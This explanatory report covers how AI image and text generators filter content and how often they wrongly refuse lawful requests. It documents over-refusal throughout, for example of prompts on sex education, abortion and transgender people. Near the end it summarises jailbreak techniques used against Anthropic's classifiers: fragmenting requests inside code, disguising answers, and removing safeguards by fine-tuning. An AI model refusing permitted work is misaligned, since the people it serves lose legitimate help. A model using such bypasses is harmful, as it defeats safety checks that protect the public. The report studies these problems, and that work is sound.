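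Some companies disclose very little about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Midjourney and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, shared the lowest score of 14. Most of the index covers topics such as training data and computing power, but it also covers enforcement. In its entry in the index, Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, Midjourney earned a point for describing how it enforces its rules and none for statistics on how often it does so.

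### Appeals and penalties

Companies give users more recourse against account penalties than against refused prompts. OpenAI tells users who think it wrongly blocked a prompt to contact its support team. Stability AI takes reports through its support portal and uses them to adjust the filter. niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?*, a help page for an anime image generator, lists common reasons why its "AI Moderator" rejects prompts, directs some users to a support channel on Discord, and explains that a rejected prompt doesn't mean a ban. These are customer service channels, and they don't give users the right to a decision that Britain's mobile customers had when they appealed to the BBFC.

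OpenAI has a form for account appeals, and a person reviews appeals against termination. Microsoft's *Account suspension* also describes an appeal. Someone whose Microsoft account is permanently suspended forfeits all licences, subscriptions and account balances. That policy covers Microsoft's services in general and is not evidence that the company has ever closed an account over refused image prompts.

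Midjourney's guidelines provide for warnings, time-outs and bans but don't mention appeals, though the company does accept some. In *Blocked from Midjourney due to accessing our services via automation*, a forum user quotes a notice that links to an appeal form, but that block was for using automated software, not for a prompt.

Which harmless prompts a filter blocks matters more when blocks lead to penalties. In the prompt log described earlier, the median user had entered 62 prompts. Suppose that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, that its errors are independent, and that three blocks bring a suspension. About 46% of users with 62 harmless prompts would have at least one wrongly blocked, but only about 2% would reach three. A sex educator whose subject raises the error rate to 20% would have about 12 of 62 harmless prompts blocked and would almost certainly be suspended. The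 rates and the three-block rule are invented, and neither OpenAI's report nor Midjourney's guidelines give the number of violations that lead to a penalty. But if prediction 1 is right, any automatic rule of this kind will mostly penalize people who work on sensitive subjects.

Human review can prevent much of this. At OpenAI, an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, but manual review typically identifies the violations that could lead to termination. Midjourney's written rules for its image editor are harsher. Anyone "attempting to violate" the guidelines with it faces suspension or a ban without a refund. In 2023, according to PetaPixel, typing one of the banned anatomical words could sometimes lock a user out temporarily.

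### Whether users hold back

Such penalties give people a reason to avoid a subject even when their request would be lawful and within the rules. In 2023, Midjourney told The Intercept's reporter that "abortion" was banned and warned that bypassing the filter to break the rules could end her access. A user who believed the block was a mistake could not be sure how the company would treat a reworded prompt. The current guidelines also warn that a prompt the filter accepts may still break the rules.

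The people quoted in the press coverage were mostly annoyed rather than deterred. One DALL-E 2 user asked on Reddit whether the program was for professionals or "for kindergartners". A Midjourney member complained that the bans made it "pretty hard to create images with feminist themes". After her prompt was refused, Rockwell looked for more banned words. The Chinese-Australian cartoonist Badiucao, whose work criticises the Chinese government, entered the subjects of his own cartoons into Baidu's generator, partly to find out whether it was censored.

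These accounts describe people being blocked, as students were by block pages on school computers. Renee Bracey Sherman, who directs We Testify, a nonprofit for people who have had abortions, came closer to describing a wider effect when she worried that word bans would cut off poor people and women of color from information they need. But she was predicting a harm that the blocks themselves would cause, even if nobody censored their own requests. Reporters also hear mainly from people who push back, and someone who quietly dropped a subject would have no refusal to show them.

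The providers could measure part of this by comparing how often users abandon a subject after a wrong block with how often they do so after a technical failure, such as a server error. A higher rate after wrong blocks would suggest that the refusal itself put people off, beyond the inconvenience of getting no picture. This comparison would still miss prompts that people never type.

### How the records compare with those for web filters

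There is much less evidence on deployed blocklists than on web filters. The Markup and the Open Rights Group could each draw on many millions of records, while perhaps a few dozen words from Midjourney's 2023 list are publicly known.

Much of the difference comes from who runs the filter. American school districts are public bodies, so The Markup could request their records. The web filter companies were private, but lawyers in the library case could question them under oath. An image generator's logs belong to the company that runs it, so reporters have had to rely on their own attempts and on users' complaints.

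Complaints are hard to interpret without logs. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a subscriber reported in July 2026 that Google's image model would draw a smiling woman on a white background but not a couple, a farmer in a wheat field or a smiling woman holding a notebook. None of the failed prompts is close to a forbidden subject, so the failures would count against prediction 1 if they were typical. But they could also be a temporary fault, and the error message did not show whether the system had blocked the prompt or the picture.

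In an earlier complaint, *Bing image creator every prompt blocked* (2023), a user of Microsoft's generator reported that after one prompt was refused, every later prompt was blocked too, even ones that had worked before. This seems more like an account restriction than a word filter, so counting each failure as a wrong block would probably misstate the filter's accuracy.

Outsiders could in principle run large tests, as the Open Rights Group did with British internet providers, but on Midjourney they would probably have to break the rules. The company bans automated use, allows each person one account and, with rare exceptions, offers no programming interface. Stanford CRFM also found no policy protecting good-faith researchers from legal action. Google's Imagen is easier to study. Testers can tell from an error message that the filter blocked the prompt, and from getting fewer images than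 requested that it blocked some of the output. They could use these signals and the adjustable settings to check prediction 2 on a deployed product.

European law has led to more disclosure about moderation, but not yet to an error rate. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the company's counts of moderation actions in the EU. OpenAI records warnings under the heading for suspensions, and a single piece of content can lead to several actions, so the total under that heading overstates the number of people locked out. The company also reports complaints, but these may undercount errors because people may be no more willing to contest a refused image than library patrons were to report a wrong block.

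The EU's decision in 2026 to place ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large services may lead to better records. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* explains that OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights as well as the spread of illegal content, and that the European Commission can investigate how the service works. To assess the risk to freedom of expression seriously, OpenAI would need to estimate how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses requests.

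### Grok and the European ban

Companies now face more pressure over what their filters miss than over what they wrongly block. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Grok users on the social network X generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, in early 2026. After an international outcry, X blocked Grok from undressing real people. The number of images shows a serious failure, but calculating an underblocking rate would also require the number of attempts.

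The outcry also helped to change the law. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported in May that EU lawmakers and member states had agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), cover realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

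The EU ban covers general-purpose generators as well as apps built to undress people. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it applies to systems sold for that purpose and to systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives "safe prompt design or abuse detection" as examples of adequate safeguards. The law therefore doesn't require a prompt blocklist, and a company could rely on other controls.

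A prompt filter can't reliably apply this law because the offence depends on consent, and a prompt doesn't show whether the person in an uploaded photograph has consented. A cautious company will refuse such requests from everyone, including adults who want to edit pictures of themselves. It may also refuse related requests, such as those for swimwear advertising or medical illustrations.

The penalties encourage that caution. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the ban sets no fine for refusing too many requests. American schools faced a similar imbalance under CIPA, and many blocked far more than it required. However, the word "reasonable" in the European ban allows for a filter that misses some requests. Nobody has yet measured whether companies have tightened their filters in response to the ban.

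Nudification sites have little reason to filter prompts. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU. National authorities are responsible for enforcement, and 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for it. While those sites stay open, stricter prompt filters on mainstream generators will do little to stop people determined to make such images, and most of the extra refusals will affect people with lawful requests.

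## Experiments with controls placed in training

A prompt filter can block a request, but the model behind it may still be able to produce the requested content. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). Training-time controls change the model itself, and researchers have tested three main kinds: removing material from the training data, erasing a concept from a finished model, and training a model to refuse.

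### Removing text before training

A language model trained without text on a subject should be able to provide little information about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone develop a weapon, using less dangerous knowledge from the same fields as a proxy.

Their filter began with a list of key terms that a language model picked out from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for these terms and kept, without further checks, the documents that contained few or none of them, which were about 92% of the total. The team could then remove all the others, or run a classifier on them and remove only those it labelled as being about the subject. In the last stage of training, which used more specialised text, the word list alone removed 9.4% of the documents, while the list and classifier together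 removed 5.0%. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list would have removed.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. On a test that did not let the models compare possible answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than guessing about the removed subject. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, a small addition for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Adding the control to an existing model would require retraining it from scratch.

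The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier attackers had consistently needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much computing. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training material than computing power, since the proxy dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

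The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Filtering therefore gave no protection in that case, and a model with a search tool could look up much of what it had not learned.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) followed up this work with medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a news story could stay in the training data without its sentence about a disease. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both methods worked better on larger models.

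Medicine was only a stand-in, but the experiment clearly shows the drawbacks of this control. The filtered model could not give even a doctor reliable medical information, and it did slightly worse in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved a harder case, in which the harmful skill is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer networks is to defending them.

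### Removing images before training

Image models can combine things they have learned separately, so removing forbidden pictures from the training data does not necessarily stop a model from producing similar ones. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much removal helps. They trained the same image model on collections of about eight million pictures that contained different numbers of unsafe ones. The unsafe label covered nudity, violence, hate, self-harm and several other subjects. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones meant to draw out unsafe images.

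| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the unfiltered collection. Removing all of them cut unsafe responses to adversarial prompts by only about a fifth and had no measurable effect on standard image-quality scores. Unsafe images that the filtering missed explain little of the remaining unsafe output. When the team kept only images that four detectors all classified as safe, the overall unsafe rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Further training on a small set of attractive, entirely safe photographs raised it from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the model became better at drawing everything.

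*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests child-safety organisations' recommendation to remove pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual images, so that a model cannot combine the two. The study reports that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses.

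The study first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. These were the best results for each type of detector on about 10,000 pictures of people from the public CC3M dataset.

| What the detector used | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption, plus a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |

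The word list had 556 entries and matched parts of words, as Cyber Patrol's list did when it blocked Frank's page. The researchers give the example of "brat", which matches "celebration". Compared with the best image-only detector, the combination caught six percentage points more of the pictures of children but wrongly flagged 24 points more of the other pictures. This is consistent with prediction 2, that stricter filters add little correct blocking and much overblocking, although this filter screened training data rather than prompts.

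The team used the combination to clean all 2.3 million pictures in CC3M, which removed 27% of them. Based on the study's estimates of how many pictures showed children, about three-quarters of the removed pictures did not show children, and about 9,800 pictures of children remained. In a second dataset of 34 million pictures with faces, the same detector left about 519,000 pictures of children.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the images. Filtering made the proxy harder to produce, but a user still had a high chance of producing it within 12 attempts. The children in images from the models trained on filtered data looked at least six years older. Fine-tuning removed most of this protection.

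A better detector might not help once the weights are public. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character introduced after an existing model was trained. They could not get the model to draw the character from a prompt, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection if a model stays on its developer's servers and none if its weights are public.

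Glasses are a simple addition to a picture, so the number of attempts may not carry over to the real offence. The study also tested filtering alone, whereas a company would probably combine it with other controls. But the datasets were small by commercial standards, and the researchers expect that more pictures of children would remain in a larger dataset after filtering, making the filter less effective.

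The filtered models also got worse at some related subjects. Those trained on the face dataset were worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in that dataset had children in them. Filtered models produced images of older women when the prompt was for a mother. A detector with fewer false positives reduced some of these effects but introduced others.

### Word lists and the C4 collection

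Developers used web-filter methods on training data well before these experiments. C4, a collection of web text that Google used to train language models, leaves out any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list includes "sex" and was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. A longer document is more likely to contain a listed word, just as a longer video has more frames that Cosmos's output filter could flag.

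In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene language, so the remaining 69% were not necessarily mistakes. Among the identities that Dodge and colleagues checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

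The largest differences were between dialects. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from software trained on tweets, which may have treated swearing as a sign of some dialects. That would exaggerate the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold difference.

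Later work found similar errors in other filters, though not against every group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web pages that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. C4's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For women and men with origins in formerly colonised countries, the figures were 3.0% and 1.6%. On this test, then, the list removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, but not a larger share for people from those countries than for Westerners. One classifier removed far fewer mentions but had a larger relative gap between Western women and men, at 0.9% and 0.3%.

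Outsiders can rarely check such filters in current models. The same study surveyed 55 technical reports and found that newer ones tend to describe their filtering in general terms. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, it found no mention of a method for removing harmful text. This resembles the secrecy of web filter companies, and prediction 6 was that prompt filters would be subject to similar secrecy.

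Adding a prompt filter to a model trained on filtered data may repeat the data filter's errors. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four data filters, including C4's list, and three classifiers that developers use to check prompts and answers. Among sentences that at least one data filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Llama Guard, one of the classifiers, flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. A model could therefore learn less about transgender people and refuse more questions about them.

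Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the data filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the share of all the filters' removals that are mistakes.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Concept erasure takes less computation than filtering the training data because the developer can start from an existing model. A typical image generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, it predicts which part of the picture is noise, and the prompt alters that prediction.

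A widely used method called ESD changes this prediction. Let p₀ be the original model's prediction without a prompt and p_c its prediction when the prompt names the concept to be erased. The difference, p_c − p₀, is the direction in which the concept's name pushes the picture. ESD retrains the model to respond to that name with p₀ − η(p_c − p₀), where η sets the strength of the change, so that the name pushes the picture away from the concept instead.

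*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods of removing nudity, violence and horror. The methods that erased more of this content often lowered the quality of pictures in general. The methods that need the least computation leave the model's weights unchanged and steer each picture while the model is making it, but users can easily get round them. Methods trained against deliberate attacks were harder to get round.

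Many of these methods identify the target only by words. Someone still has to choose which words stand for violence, as when writing a blocklist, and a word they missed may produce the same picture.

It is hard to stop an image model from writing offensive words in its pictures, such as a slur on a shop sign, without also garbling harmless words. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing methods and measured how much each changed the lettering in the pictures. A good method would change only the offensive words. Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder (the part that turns a prompt into numbers), changed offensive words by 2.77 on the paper's scale and harmless ones by 2.75. AURA, which dampens the parts of a network most active in offensive text, scored 2.56 and 2.20. ESD seemed more selective, but it had to be tested on an older model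 that could hardly write legible words even without it.

Safe-CLIP had looked much better in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues. With filtered training data, it lowered the overall unsafe rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, and the safety retraining barely affected image quality. The quality scores did not measure whether a harmless sign was still readable.

Kumar and colleagues propose a fix that comes close to putting a word list into the model. They retrain the text encoder on pairs that map each offensive word to a harmless word with a similar form. They report that this suppresses offensive lettering and preserves the rest, though its coverage presumably depends on which words are in the pairs.

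The best evidence on whether erasure lasts after a model is published comes from text models. *Deep Ignorance* also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a chosen subject. At first it worked about as well as data filtering, and unlike filtering, it stopped models from using an answer contained in a passage in the prompt. But the effect soon wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed only a thirteenth as much text to undo another erasure method as to undo the removal of tokens before training.

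### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds without removing what it knows. A developer collects forbidden requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with useful answers, then trains the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of this process. Beam's developers filtered sexual material and sensitive personal information out of the training data, trained a separate copy of the model on the principles it should follow, and then trained the final model to imitate that copy and a more capable model.

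This control needs far less computing than training a new model, and it can stop a user who asks directly for something forbidden. Its main drawback for other users is over-refusal, which the benchmarks measured. The model still has the knowledge, so someone who finds the right wording may still get it.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals even when nobody intends it to. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, made the model Qwen2.5 much less safe but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. A company that adapts a public model for customer service could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

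Filtering the data before refusal training can make that training easier or harder. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose data had been filtered of individual medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the other requests. The model whose data had been filtered of whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

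### Choosing between training and a prompt filter

A prompt's wording poorly predicts what an image generator will draw, which is a good reason to change the model itself. Chen and colleagues had people label 8,015 pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion and used software to score how offensive each prompt was. Prompts from the message board 4chan all scored as highly offensive, but only 23% of their pictures showed nudity, violence or horror. The share was 76% for a small set of prompts built from templates, although almost half of those prompts scored as harmless. A filter that relied on these scores would have blocked many prompts whose pictures showed no nudity, violence or horror.

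Filtering the training data may also inconvenience ordinary users less, because harmless words in their prompts don't trigger block notices. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering did not measurably lower image quality. But general quality scores can fail to reflect the loss of one subject, as they mostly did in the child-filtering study. Users who get a poor picture of a playground also see no error message that they could report.

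How well the protection lasts depends on what the developer removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but badly for general behaviour such as being insulting. Two other teams they cite found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack, even after safety training. The image results fit this pattern only partly. Removing unsafe pictures affected nudity and sexual content most, and hate and self-harm hardly at all. But fine-tuning easily brought back a Pokémon, which is also a precise subject. This may be because a model can learn what something looks like from a few pictures but needs many documents to learn a field of biology.

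Prompt filters also have advantages when the provider runs the model. In the tests of offensive lettering, an ordinary text classifier flagged every offensive word in the prompts, making it far more reliable than any of the three existing erasure methods. But Kumar and colleagues note that such classifiers miss phrases like "yellow fever", which is a disease on a hospital poster but can be a sexual slur when it appears beside certain people.

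A provider can also relax a prompt filter for a doctor or a security researcher, but knowledge missing from the model is unavailable to every user. To get around this, O'Brien and colleagues propose letting trusted users' sessions consult a database of the removed material, provided the model stays on the developer's servers.

Mistakes in filtering training data also take longer to correct than mistakes in a prompt blocklist, because the model has to be trained on any documents that were wrongly removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that a developer may discover a data filtering failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over.

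## Checking the output instead of the prompt

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can check its output instead. For images, a classifier scores the finished picture for each kind of forbidden content and blocks it if any score passes a cut-off. For text, a classifier can score an answer while the model is writing it and stop the answer partway through.

An output filter checks what the model made, so a user can't get past it merely by finding a word that nobody listed. It also works better for prompts whose results vary. In the earlier example of such a prompt, a user who generated 20 pictures had a 46% chance of getting at least one that was forbidden. An output filter that caught 87.3% of forbidden pictures, the rate OpenAI measured for a recent one, would cut that chance to about 7%. The user would still get most of the harmless pictures, unless the filter often mistook them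 for forbidden ones, as early image filters did.

### Deserts, deer and penguins

In 2001 a few web filters already analysed images. CSIRO tested one of them, EyeGuard, for the Australian regulator. It blocked about 80% of the pornographic sites and about 65% of the art and photography sites, though these percentages are rough because CSIRO had to test it by hand on part of its list. Heins and colleagues explain that EyeGuard blocked every image above a certain size that contained colours resembling Caucasian skin, including ordinary faces and desert scenes. It treated a colour much as a keyword filter treats a word. It missed pornography that was small, oddly lit or in black and white, and presumably also missed many pictures of people with darker skin.

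Ana Luisa Rotta tested another product, LookThatUp, which gave each image a pornography score from 1 to 100, for the European NetProtect project. Of 100 pornographic images, it failed to analyse 27 and scored about a quarter of the rest below 70. A filter with a cut-off of 70 would therefore have missed about 45 of the 100 if it let through the images LookThatUp couldn't analyse. LookThatUp also scored nearly a quarter of 100 harmless images above 70, including a waterskier in a swimsuit and two deer in a forest. It did better on a second harmless set of landscapes, famous places and animals, but still gave high scores to sheep, dogs, koalas and penguins. Rotta still thought it would be a useful part of the project's own filter.

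Other testers had reported that a third product, WIPE, recognised more than 96% of pornographic images and wrongly flagged 9% to 18% of harmless ones. If 1.1% of images on the open web were pornographic, the share Stark found for pages, then even at the 9% rate about 89% of the images WIPE blocked would be harmless. Nunberg told the court in the American library case that image filters were worse than text filters, and that flesh-coloured pictures of pigs, pudding and Barbie dolls easily fooled them.

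### Image and video filters now

OpenAI has trained a model to reason about its content policies and now uses it to check pictures and videos. The model accepts both text and images. For its video generator Sora 2, the company scans the frames, written descriptions of the scenes and a transcript of the audio. A filter that looked only at the frames could miss a hateful speech by an ordinary-looking speaker.

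OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) unusually reports both kinds of error at the output stage. Testers wrote thousands of prompts intended to cause trouble, and OpenAI ran them through a version of the model that would not refuse. It then graded the videos and checked which ones its filters would block. These error rates are calculated from the published success rates.

| Category | Forbidden videos missed | Acceptable videos blocked |
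|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Differences in strictness don't fully explain why the filter's errors varied by category. It missed the fewest forbidden videos and blocked the most acceptable ones in the self-harm category, which looks like the usual trade-off between the two kinds of error. But it made fewer errors of both kinds on sexual videos with a real person's likeness than on those without.

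At the rates in the first row, most blocks would still be wrong on a service where forbidden videos were rare. If one video in a hundred were forbidden sexual content, about 80% of the blocked videos would be acceptable. The actual share would probably be lower, because the acceptable videos in the test came from troublesome prompts and would have been harder to judge than videos from ordinary users.

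OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results for the whole system, so it doesn't separate prompt blocks from output blocks. One of the two new models, Sunburst, showed the user an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts designed to produce one. The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and returned a safe picture for 10.4%, but it blocked only 10.2% of the prompts about wrongdoing and returned a safe picture for 86.9%. Among prompts that did not produce a safe picture, it blocked more than 99% of the sexual ones but 78% of those about wrongdoing. Pictures that help someone commit a crime may be harder to detect than nudity because they can look like ordinary diagrams or documents.

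OpenAI gives no figures in that card for acceptable pictures blocked or for errors on art, medical images or different skin tones. Outsiders therefore can't use it to judge whether EyeGuard's mistakes persist in a milder form.

Users can't easily judge an output block either, because they never see the picture. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains of requesting six pictures and receiving none, even on the "low" moderation setting. The error message showed that the filter had blocked the output rather than the prompt, under the category "sexual". It didn't show whether the model had drawn something sexual that the developer didn't ask for or the filter had misread harmless pictures.

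### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built text filters to stop universal jailbreaks. These are ways of prompting a model that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers on each subject. The team translated, reworded and disguised these examples to add variety, then used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

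After every token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, using only the part written so far. The system stops the answer when that estimate passes a threshold, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a prototype classifier system. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, and the team estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No submitted attack got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to succeed, but only because a fault let the system deliver up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a real product.

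A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of attacks unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. Wrong refusals increased more for questions about chemistry, which is consistent with prediction 1. The 95% figure is for attacks the team assembled beforehand, and a person who could study each refusal and try again might succeed more often.

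### Reading the answer with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers later got past the pair of classifiers. One was to scatter a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through computer code and tell the model to reassemble it. The other was to tell the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The answer classifier was not given that instruction, so the answer looked harmless.

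These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but 32% when the team disguised the questions with one of the attacks and 49% with another. An attacker who found a lighter disguise would lose less of the model's capability.

Anthropic's remedy was a single classifier that reads each part of the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute to run, so the team split the work into two stages. A classifier that needed little compute screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decided whether to refuse. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that checks the model's internal activity using very little compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

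In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The amount of computation is relative to the first system.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
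| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk attacks instead of one, a difference that could be luck. Bounty participants may also be less skilled than the attackers who matter most. Expert testers outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026 that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together.

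Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. When they reran the older design, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from changes other than the design, such as different training data or cut-offs. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

These percentages include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, so they are not overblocking rates. But since nearly all traffic must be harmless, the final system's overblocking rate can't be much above 0.05%. Britain's internet providers had overblocking rates of 0.2% to 0.6% according to Rowe and King's figures, though the providers' filters covered many more subjects.

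Even so, most of the refusals could be wrong. The system refuses about 50 requests in every 100,000. If ten of those 100,000 were for help with a weapon and the system caught all ten, the other 40 refusals (80%) would be mistakes. Most refusals would be correct only if more than one request in 4,000 was forbidden. A company may reasonably accept that error rate for weapons, where one miss could be disastrous and few people receive a wrong refusal. It would be harder to justify for a subject that many people ask about innocently.

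### Monitors of internal activity

For each token that a language model reads or writes, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to calculate ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

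Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. The team averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a refusal. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give an uncertain score to a harmless paragraph that opens both a safe answer and a dangerous one, because the label describes the whole exchange.

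On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier the team had built from a small Claude model. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did, so a company that used the probe alone would inconvenience more scientists.

A probe needs access to the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues had argued that a reliable filter must have such access. Anthropic has it for its own models, but a customer who uses a model through an API normally doesn't.

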